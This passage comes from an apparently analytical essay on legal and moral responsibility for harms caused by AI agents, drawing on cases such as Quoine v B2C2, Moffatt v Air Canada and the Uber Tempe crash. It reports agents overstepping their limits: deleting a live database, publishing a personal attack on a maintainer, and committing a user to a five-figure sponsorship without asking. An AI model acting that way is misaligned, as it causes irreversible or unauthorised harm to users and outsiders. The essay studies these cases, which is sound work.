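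Replay may also be impossible. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing agents' runs, notes that a text log is not enough to reconstruct hidden state, irreversible operations or outside services that have since changed. All three problems affect PocketOS. A faithful replay would need the session log, a copy of the storage as it was, and an imitation of Railway's API as it worked before the 48-hour delay.

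### From causes to shares

Causal analysis can therefore show who might be responsible and rule out some people, such as whoever typed the faulty minimum that the midnight script never used. But it cannot divide responsibility among those who remain, and some of the clearest evidence for this comes from two supporters of formulas.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, call a division of damages "unobjectionable" if every party, and every group of parties, pays at least the loss it would have caused alone and at most the loss it added to what the others would have caused. In the missing-cap case, each factor alone would have caused no loss and each added the entire loss, so every split qualifies, including one in which a single party pays everything. In the double-error case, each error alone would have caused the entire loss and neither added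 any loss to the other's, so no split qualifies.

The Shapley value still assigns half to each because it gives equal shares to parties with the same causal role. That is reasonable if nothing else distinguishes them. But the system provider and the model developer are likely to disagree about whether anything does, since one may have ignored an obvious danger while the other took every available precaution.

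An investigator needs some kind of standard even to list the causes. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that equations alone do not match people's judgements about causes, and added a theory of what normally happens. The refund tool lacks countless rules that would have stopped the payment, including one that rejects all refunds on Tuesdays. An investigator lists the missing cap and ignores the missing Tuesday rule because a refund tool ought to have a cap.

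The best reply is that defenders of formulas don't rely on causation alone. Ferey and Dehez also use a *weighted* Shapley value, in which a judge gives the parties different weights to reflect their fault. They argue that this matches the procedure in the Restatement, which first divides a loss by causation as far as possible and then divides each remaining part by responsibility.

The main illustration is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in 2001. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first sum, because the hospital had no part in the fall, and for 25% of the second.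 The hospital was responsible for the other 75%. The bank's total was £81,947 and the hospital's was £84,006.

A formula of this kind prevents a court from charging a party for harm it did not cause. It also makes the court's judgement visible, because any unobjectionable division implies a set of weights that others can examine and compare with those in similar cases. This could help courts. *Causality and Association* (2007), which compares statistical and legal approaches, describes one Australian decision that approved equal shares and another that refused them, where successive employers had exposed a worker to different amounts and kinds of asbestos. Formal measures can also be close to ordinary thinking. In experiments that *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews, Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted people's judgements of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual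 test did.

This reply is convincing for losses that come in stages, and PocketOS's loss may be one of them. The restoration was quick, so if it had started promptly, the deletion might have disrupted PocketOS for only an afternoon. The disruption over the rest of the weekend required both the deletion and a delay in recovering the data. A person or company responsible only for the delay should pay nothing towards the first afternoon's losses.

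The overpayment of 4,752 has no stages, so the formula divides all of it according to weights, which it does not supply. In *Webb*, the judges chose 25% and 75% because they considered the hospital's negligence "much more responsible for the amputation". To set weights for a missing cap and a wrong amount, a court would likewise have to judge what each company knew and what it should have done.

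## Whom people blame, and when blame is deserved

People judge who is to blame long before a court does, and often before anyone has established who knew what. These quick judgements can influence the law, because judges and juries rely partly on common sense. Whether someone deserves the blame is a separate question, which depends on what they could control and know.

### Experiments with a bank-hacking story

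Carro and Lagnado ran five online studies with native English speakers in Britain and the United States, recruiting 50 people for the first and about 160 for each of the others. Participants read a story in which a user, Henry Brown, and a widely used AI system both contribute to hacking hundreds of bank accounts. In the basic version, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides on its own to break into the accounts.

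Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each rating had its own scale, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less. The table gives the average blame ratings.

| Study | Version of the story | Human | AI | Developer |
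|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI chooses to hack | 45.0 | 78.4 | |
| 2 | User orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | |
| 2 | AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | |
| 2 | AI chooses the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | |
| 3 | AI orders a human to hack | 87.1 | 57.3 | |
| 3 | AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93.9 | 25.9 | |
| 4 | User orders the hacking, developer ignored a warning | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
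| 4 | AI chooses to hack, developer skipped tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| 5 | User orders the hacking, AI has two parts | 92.9 | 48.1 (language model), 49.7 (agentic tool) | |
| 5 | AI chooses to hack, AI has two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 (language model), 79.3 (agentic tool) | |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the hacking, and whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without him or without the AI, but they blamed him nearly twice as much as the AI, so blame did not simply follow the but-for test. Participants' ratings of who caused the losses mostly followed the same pattern as their ratings of blame.

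The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The human received a blame score of 87.1, compared with 47.4 for an AI that hacked on a user's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the human as freer to refuse.

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer released the AI to beat its competitors even though its own tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks. In the other, the developer had not tested enough, and Brown left the AI unsupervised while he bought groceries. Brown was more careless here than in the second study, but his blame rating fell from 49.7 to 36.4. Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduces what people attribute to the user but not what they attribute to the AI. The evidence for that contrast is weak for blame, because the AI's rating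 also fell slightly and the two falls did not differ significantly.

The fifth study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that retrieved passwords and moved the money. When the AI had chosen to hack, this description cut Brown's blame from 49.7 to 28.2, although he had acted no differently. Counting the template's authors separately changed the shares a formula produced, and counting the AI's parts separately seems to change people's intuitions too. Participants also blamed the tool more than the model that directed it. That made some sense in the story, where the tool acted "autonomously", but in an agent like the shop's, ordinary software carries out the model's choices.

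These results apply only indirectly to templates and models. All five studies used one kind of story, about a crime that was clearly not a mistake, and people may react differently to an error such as a refund 100 times too large. No version included anyone who wrote a workflow, set permissions or deployed an agent for a business. The developer was careless in both versions, so the high ratings do not show how people would treat a careful one. The earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review is mixed. In some studies people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, while in another they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision about farming. Above all, the ratings record what online participants in two countries thought, and people can blame someone who does not deserve it.

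### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for deserved blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), writes that people are responsible only if they know the facts surrounding their action and can choose freely in light of them. But someone who didn't know the facts and should have checked can still deserve blame.

The engineer who left the cap out of the refund tool could easily have added it. They could not have known that this particular complaint would produce a refund of 4,800, but knowing that models sometimes get numbers wrong and that the tool would pay any amount was enough to deserve blame.

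The conditions are harder to apply to a company, because one person may have the knowledge and another the control. The Railway employee who had explained instant deletion to another customer may have had no say over the design. If the people who did have a say had not heard of the danger, perhaps no individual meets both conditions. One can still blame the company for having no way to get that knowledge to them. PocketOS did not know what its token could do, and whether that is an excuse depends on how much a careful customer would have checked before storing the token.

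The user often has the weakest control. An employee who passes a complaint to the shop's agent cannot see or change the refund tool, and may reasonably assume that somebody has made it safe. That changes if the employee writes a reckless instruction, or sees the refund amount before the money is sent and can stop it.

A model meets a version of each condition. It could have produced 48, and if the order record was in its input, it had the relevant fact. But people disagree about whether producing one figure instead of another counts as a free decision, and whether having a record in its input counts as knowing what the record means.

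### The responsibility gap

Matthias used these conditions to argue that some machines cause harm that nobody can justly be blamed for. Traditionally, he writes, operators are responsible for machines that work as specified, and manufacturers for machines that don't. He thinks a machine that learns can fall outside both rules. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator did not choose this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it.

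1. Programmers lose control as programming techniques advance. They can read and correct each line of a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that they cannot interpret directly.
2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour.
3. A machine that adapts to new situations has to keep learning while in use, so it will make mistakes in use.
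4. Human supervision is often impossible or too expensive, because the machine is faster or has more information than its supervisor.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot handle the tasks.

Model developers do lose control, since they did not write a rule that produced 4,800, but this is much less true of the people who wrote the template, because they can read and change its ordinary code and instructions.

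Continued learning is less characteristic of today's agents than of Matthias's lift, because a language model has usually finished training before a shop starts to use it. The model's behaviour still varies with its input during a run, so nobody can predict every output. But the shop can test the same model on hundreds of old complaints before letting it pay anyone, whereas a test of the lift becomes less informative as the lift keeps learning.

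He remarks that if every machine could have a human expert watching it, nobody would need the machine. This is a strong argument against checking everything, but a weaker one against checking a few dangerous steps. A person cannot usefully review every line a coding agent reads, but can approve the deletion of a database. He also claims that society needs these machines, but even if it needs coding agents, no one needs to leave a key that can delete live data where an agent will find it.

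Many critics reply that the fault lies in the decision to delegate. Someone who hands a task to a machine controls that decision and knows the machine is unpredictable. Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but he treats that as a different point. He also dismisses statistics, arguing that a high success rate across many lifts does not rule out an error. But statistics are what matters when deciding whether to delegate. If the shop had found in testing that its agent overpaid in 30 of 100 similar complaints, it would deserve blame for running the agent without a cap, even though it could not have predicted which customer would get the money.

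This reply closes the gap only where the delegation was careless. Suppose the shop had tested thoroughly, capped refunds at 100 and checked the larger ones by hand, and the agent still paid 90 instead of 48. There might be nobody to blame for the lost 42. Matthias accepts the same result when an operator loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no one's fault, and says that society then bears the cost. This is tolerable when the loss is small, but victims of a large loss would have a real grievance and nobody to direct it at.

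In describing the responsibility gap, Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame people who lacked sufficient control. He did not predict that people would stop blaming each other. Carro and Lagnado say their findings run counter to the responsibility gap because participants still held humans responsible when the AI chose the means, but ratings of blame cannot settle whether Matthias was right.

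### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. When the system fails, the nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure over which that person had limited control.

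One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters where the trouble began.

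The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. American coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on this type of aircraft, but this plane still had the old ones. The design of the controls also left each pilot unaware of what the other was doing.

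Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. She points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when few people know what the machine did.

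That may explain why participants in the experiments blamed the AI more than Brown when it chose to hack. They knew from the story that the AI had acted on its own initiative and, in one version, that its developer had skipped tests. Newspaper readers rarely have such facts in the first week. Elish's evidence, however, comes from a few cases that she selected, so it shows how the pattern works but not how common it is.

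### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to supervise the car. Elish reports that the local police chief soon told a journalist that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions,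 so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second and rely on the driver instead, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. It did not alert her until that second was over, and then it began only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften a collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

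Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its failure to address *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, so its finding of probable cause does not establish who deserved blame.

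The criminal case assigned blame more narrowly. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

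Vasquez deserved some of the blame. She could not control the braking software, but she could choose whether to watch the road, and she knew that watching it was her job. Unlike her, the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments.

Uber also met both conditions. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training covered the danger. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber's test cars in Tempe had been in earlier crashes. About five months before Herzberg's death, Uber had removed the second employee from each car. It filmed the remaining driver but rarely reviewed the recordings. Research had long shown that people are bad at watching for rare failures, yet Uber relied mainly on one person's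 attention to protect against a failure it expected.

Elish's idea of a crumple zone therefore fits the outcome in Tempe better than it fits the driver's conduct. Someone at fault can still be in the crumple zone if she takes nearly all the blame while people who had more control over the system take little.

Companies can put an employee in the same position by adding a human approval step to an agent. Suppose the shop has one employee approve 960 refunds in an eight-hour day, which leaves 30 seconds for each. After weeks of correct amounts, the employee approves the 4,800 refund. The log will record a human decision, but most of the fault lies with whoever set the pace. The employee would deserve more of the blame if the shop had allowed enough time, displayed the amount owed and flagged unusually large payments.

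### Whether blaming the model does any work

There is a good case that blaming the model achieves nothing. Matthias describes responsibility as either owing an explanation of one's intentions or being a fair target for reactions such as resentment and censure. A model will produce an explanation on request, but the PocketOS agent's "confession" shows that such an explanation can be worth little. Censure works on people because they remember what they did, care what others think and may act differently next time. The agent's apology did not retrain the model, and a new session would ordinarily start with no record of the apology. Elish considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice.

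Blaming the model may also do harm. When Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI", he drew attention to the agent and away from an interface that deleted data instantly. The fifth experiment suggests that such descriptions can affect blame, since participants blamed the user less when the story gave the AI more parts.

On the other hand, judging the model's choice can reveal something that a list of causes leaves out. Suppose the order record lists 48 and the model requests 4,800. Now suppose the record wrongly lists 4,800 and the model copies it. In both cases the cap is missing and the same sum goes out. But the model chose badly only in the first case, while in the second it did what a careful clerk might have done. The shop should take the first case to the model developer and the second to whoever keeps its records. Judging the choice can also be a matter of fairness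 to people. Brown, who asked only for money, can reasonably insist that breaking into a bank was not his choice.

A sceptic can answer that this requires only a finding that the model failed, as a car's brakes might fail. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike brakes, can often follow an instruction to ask before deleting anything. It makes sense to criticise a model for ignoring a clear instruction or a fact in its input, and its developer can use that criticism in training.

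Blame has no fixed total, so judging the model's choice harshly does not reduce the blame due to the people involved, such as the engineer who left out the cap. Companies have an obvious interest in arguing that it does, but California no longer lets them defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

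## When a model's choice counts as its deployer's act

The defence that California abolished concerned *attribution*, or whether an act counts as a particular person's own. Attribution comes before any question about care. Suppose the shop's agent promises the customer 4,800 in writing instead of sending it. If the promise counts as the shop's, the shop may owe the money even if it built the agent carefully. Otherwise, the customer cannot enforce it as a promise, even if the shop was careless.

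### The excuse that the AI acted alone

California's bill AB 316 became law in October 2025 and is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The rule only removes one excuse. It doesn't make anyone liable, so an injured person still has to prove an ordinary claim such as negligence. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of another person or entity. A shop could still blame the company that trained the model. It presumably could not ask a jury to assign the model a share of the fault, because the section defines AI as a kind of system, not as a person or entity.

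A defendant could revive the barred excuse by arguing about foreseeability, since saying that nobody could have predicted a particular output comes close to saying that the AI did it alone. A court can avoid this by asking whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable, as a wrong amount was for the engineer who left out the cap. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, credits this approach to the legal scholar Anat Lior, but objects that it shows only that somebody owed a duty of care, not how to divide fault among several parties.

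A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse without relying on a statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, the airline's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

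The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. It did not enforce the promise as a contract, although *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the case as one in which software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer. Attribution established only that the false statement was Air Canada's, and negligent misrepresentation also requires a lack of reasonable care.

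### Contracts made by software

In contract law, attribution alone can be enough to bind someone, because people must usually keep their promises whether or not they were careless in making them. American law has long treated contracts made by software as binding on the people who use it. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to adopt. Every state except New York has done so, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

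The act calls a program an *electronic agent* if someone uses it to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing each step. In the West Virginia Code's version, *Automated transaction* lets two such agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The drafters' example was a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. They reasoned that the program is a tool, and that people are responsible for what their tools do because a tool has "no independent volition of its own".

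In their commentary, the drafters assumed that an electronic agent works within preset programming, but they allowed that artificial intelligence might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically". In that case, they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The federal counterpart from 2000, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code, is even less help with a model's choices. It protects contracts made by electronic agents so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it gives no test for attribution.

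For most agents in use today, the uniform act still gives a fairly clear starting point. The shop chose to let software write to its customers, so the promise of 4,800 is the shop's. PocketOS's deletion request would probably count as PocketOS's too, at least in its dealings with Railway, because the act accepts security procedures as evidence of who sent a message and the request carried PocketOS's token. That attribution would not settle whether Railway should have carried out the request immediately.

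The act treats a person's errors differently from a machine's. Suppose a customer means to order 100 items from the shop's agent but types 1,000. If the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, the customer can escape the order, provided they promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have not benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right by contract. The National Conference wanted to encourage businesses to add safeguards such as a confirmation screen.

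The shop has no matching right when its own agent gets a number wrong. The drafters called this a "system error" and left it to the general law of mistake, unless the sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it. Under that law, a mistaken party can sometimes escape a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. A customer who had paid 48 for a lamp would have reason to know that an offer to refund 4,800 was wrong. It is harder to say what either side had reason to know when both used software and no person was monitoring the exchange.

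### Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main *market-maker*, which means it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other traders could always find someone to deal with. Quoine estimated that it made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades. B2C2 was a smaller market-maker on the same exchange, and its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software.

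Boonen's software based its prices on other traders' orders. It could not run if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own market-making program to match. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for ether and bitcoin. Its existing orders dwindled, and by 19 April so few remained that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine as possibly unable to repay it. The software automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price because almost nobody else was selling.

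The software made thirteen trades at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although under its terms a completed order was "irreversible". B2C2 sued, and Quoine's main defence was that the contracts resulted from a mistake.

All five judges accepted that a contract could exist even though no person on either side knew about it, but they disagreed about when a mistake should undo such a contract. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what a party knew or ought to have known, but everyone involved had left the trading to software.

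Boonen's program was *deterministic*, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, so the four judges in the majority reasoned that it could do only what he had programmed it to do. They therefore asked what he had in mind when he wrote it: did he know, or should he have known, that nobody would take his price except by mistake, and did he mean to exploit this? They also counted anything that he or whoever was running the program learned before the trades.

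B2C2 won on this test. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it from a very high figure to 50 and then to 10, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever trade at it. He did not learn of Quoine's failure until after the trades.

The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake. The programs had agreed on the price exactly as designed, so the borrowers had been wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. The court compared this with an 1871 English case about a man who bought oats he believed were old. Such a buyer is bound, even if the seller knows what he believes, unless the age of the oats is part of the bargain.

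The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He thought the answer was obvious, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it wrong to ignore the state of the market just because the parties had delegated their trading to computers. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or any outsider.

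The majority called it "wholly artificial" to imagine a human looking at the trades. Both sides had chosen a method of trading that gave nobody a final look, and neither had bargained for a right to review the results. Mance replied that contract law already depends on what people must reasonably have understood, as well as what they actually thought. In his view, traders who accept the risks of automation do not agree to be bound by trades that result from an obvious malfunction.

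### When nobody wrote the terms

The majority's test is hard to apply when a language model chose the terms. Suppose the shop uses an agent to buy stock. A supplier's faulty software offers 1,000 chairs at 0.48 each instead of 48, and the agent accepts within seconds. The people who wrote the agent's template told it to buy chairs cheaply but never thought about this price. The people who trained the model had never heard of the shop. None of them knew of the mistake or meant to exploit it, so on the majority's test the supplier has to deliver the chairs.

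Almost any contract that a model negotiates would produce the same result. The majority quoted a warning from the academic critics Low and Mik that people who use automated contracting might become immune from the law of mistake, and answered it by looking for knowledge of a *type* of mistake at the time of programming. That answer works if somebody wrote the relevant behaviour into the template. If the shop's instructions told the agent to hunt for pricing errors and accept before the seller noticed, a court could find the intention in those instructions. The court could also hold the shop to what it learned later, for example if an employee saw the agent accepting absurd prices and let it continue. But when the model made the choice and nobody had thought about the possibility, there is little human knowledge for a court to assess.

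Making the model deterministic would not help. A programmer can reduce or remove the randomness in how a model picks its words, so that the same input gives the same output, or nearly so. The court inferred from determinism that the program does only what its author told it to do. That was reasonable for Boonen's software, in which he had typed the number 10 himself, but it does not follow for a language model, which can give the same answer every time without anyone having chosen that answer.

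The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop to meet this kind of difficulty, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". The law could, for example, treat the model's input, or what it wrote during the run, as the deployer's knowledge. If the log contained "this looks like a pricing error, so accept quickly", the supplier would have a strong argument. But a model's explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable, and the rule would favour a deployer whose agent was similar but wrote nothing of the kind.

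Mance's test avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's actual state of mind when the contract was made. A reasonable buyer who saw chairs at 0.48 would suspect an error, whoever or whatever accepted the offer. His test is less certain to apply, especially where there is no market price to compare with. It also protects people only from glaring errors, so a deployer whose agent pays 20% too much is left with a bad bargain. Even so, it is a better rule for models than looking for a programmer who chose the terms.

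### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Outside contract law, an agent may harm someone who never agreed to deal with it. Yao proposes sorting such cases under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, by drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan and act together. Yao claims only that AI systems imitate shared planning well enough for people to rely on them as partners, not that they truly share plans with people. Yao would therefore sort the cases by how the harmful step was related to the person's plan.

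| Kind of interaction | What happens | Existing doctrine | Who tends to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person directs each step and decides what to do with the output | Defective products and inadequate warnings | The tool's maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning, agent acts | A person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
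| Joint planning, person acts | The AI recommends something and a person carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | A professional who failed to check, or a developer whose product hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Employees who abandon their work, and strict product liability | The developer |

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in doing their work because the employer controls how they do it. A client who hires an independent contractor for a result, and leaves the methods to the contractor, generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao compares the user of an agent to such a client. For autonomous drift, Yao relies on the distinction between a *detour*, in which an employee strays slightly from an assigned task, and a *frolic*, in which the employee abandons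 the task and the employer is not liable.

Yao proposes that a court classify a harmful step by using the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by being irreversible or affecting an outsider, without anyone confirming it? An unauthorised step that still served the person's goal counts as joint planning, while a step that served a new goal counts as drift.

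The classification applies to each step, so one incident can fall into several categories. Yao's example is a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after its code contribution was rejected. Its operator had asked it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. That was joint planning. Writing the attack was closer to drift. Publishing it was a different issue, because the system let the agent post without a person's approval.

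### The Davos sponsorship

Yao's main example of joint planning comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

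Under the four questions, the agent plausibly used an unauthorised means to pursue the goal Heyneman had set. Buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into a conference, but the agent made a large financial commitment without asking him. Yao concludes that a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the system had no spending cap or confirmation step, though Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay.

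But the organisers cared most about whether Heyneman had promised them 24,000 francs. That is a question of contract, and Yao's framework is about tort. A rule on who compensates Heyneman for an unwanted commitment cannot determine whether he is bound by it.

*Agency law*, the law on people who act for others, answers the question more directly. An agent can bind the person it acts for, the *principal*, if the principal gave it permission (*actual authority*) or if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that it had permission (*apparent authority*). Heyneman's request for meetings probably didn't give the agent actual authority to buy a sponsorship. Apparent authority would depend on how he had presented the agent to others. If he had let it write from his own email account, the businessman may have had no reason to doubt that the offer came from Heyneman.

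The uniform act's theory could be harsher on Heyneman. If the agent is only a tool, its authority doesn't matter, and he is bound by its promise unless the law of mistake releases him. Treating software as a tool can therefore bind a user to a deal that a human assistant could not have made for him.

Authority also mattered more in *Quoine* than the arguments in court suggested. The exchange's software placed the buy orders on the borrowers' behalf, and one borrower's account did not contain most of the bitcoin that the software committed. Mance thought there was at least a question whether Quoine had apparent authority to do this, but neither side had explored it.

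Apparent authority would give sensible results for many agents. A shop that puts an agent in its customer chat has presented it as able to settle ordinary complaints, so a customer who complains about a lamp that cost 48 should be able to rely on an offer of 48, or even 90. No customer could reasonably believe that the shop had authorised 4,800. The customer's reasonable belief would set the limit, and the court would not need to determine what the model or its programmers knew.

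### How far the comparison with human agents holds

Like Yao, Gabison and Xian compare AI agents with human ones, but they assume that the person or company using an agent has enough control over it to be *vicariously liable*, which means liable for the agent's wrongs without being at fault. Yao thinks that a user who sets only the goal lacks that control. A user could therefore be liable or not for the same agent's wrongs, depending on whether a court compared the agent to an employee or a contractor.

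The comparison with a contractor has the awkward consequence that a more carefully written template would create more vicarious liability. A shop that scripts each step resembles an employer, while one that tells its agent to "deal with complaints" and gives it a bank account resembles a client who hired a contractor. Yao limits this by treating blanket permission as the user's own carelessness, and by leaving deployers liable for systems that lack safeguards. A shop that deploys its own agent could not escape liability by calling itself a mere user. But these limits then assign the liability that the comparison was supposed to assign.

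The comparison also leaves open who takes the contractor's place. Excusing the client is tolerable partly because the injured person can sue the contractor. A model cannot pay damages, so Yao has to substitute either the developer or the deployer.

Gabison and Xian acknowledge the more basic problem that agency requires both sides to consent, which a model cannot meaningfully do. Rewording a request can also change a model's behaviour. They note that many scholars therefore prefer to treat agents' failures as product defects, but think that negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit agents better as they become more autonomous and more like services. A court following this approach would have to judge the model's conduct as if it were a person's, because vicarious liability normally requires that the employee did something wrong.

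Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look for technical ways to prevent them, rather than applying the law directly to software. An employer relies on incentives and penalties to keep a human agent within bounds, but a programmer can use the interfaces that software calls to limit what it can do. This approach is clearly right in the refund example, since a cap in the payment tool would work better than any legal duty placed on the model.

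A cap on payments would have worked less well in Davos, where the agent apparently made its commitment during a negotiation, because a cap does not stop an agent that can send messages from promising to pay. A technical limit also cannot determine who bears the loss after it fails. Some businesses accept their agent's statements as their own. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose company used AI for customer service and who honoured the wrong prices it quoted.

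### Whether model developers escape

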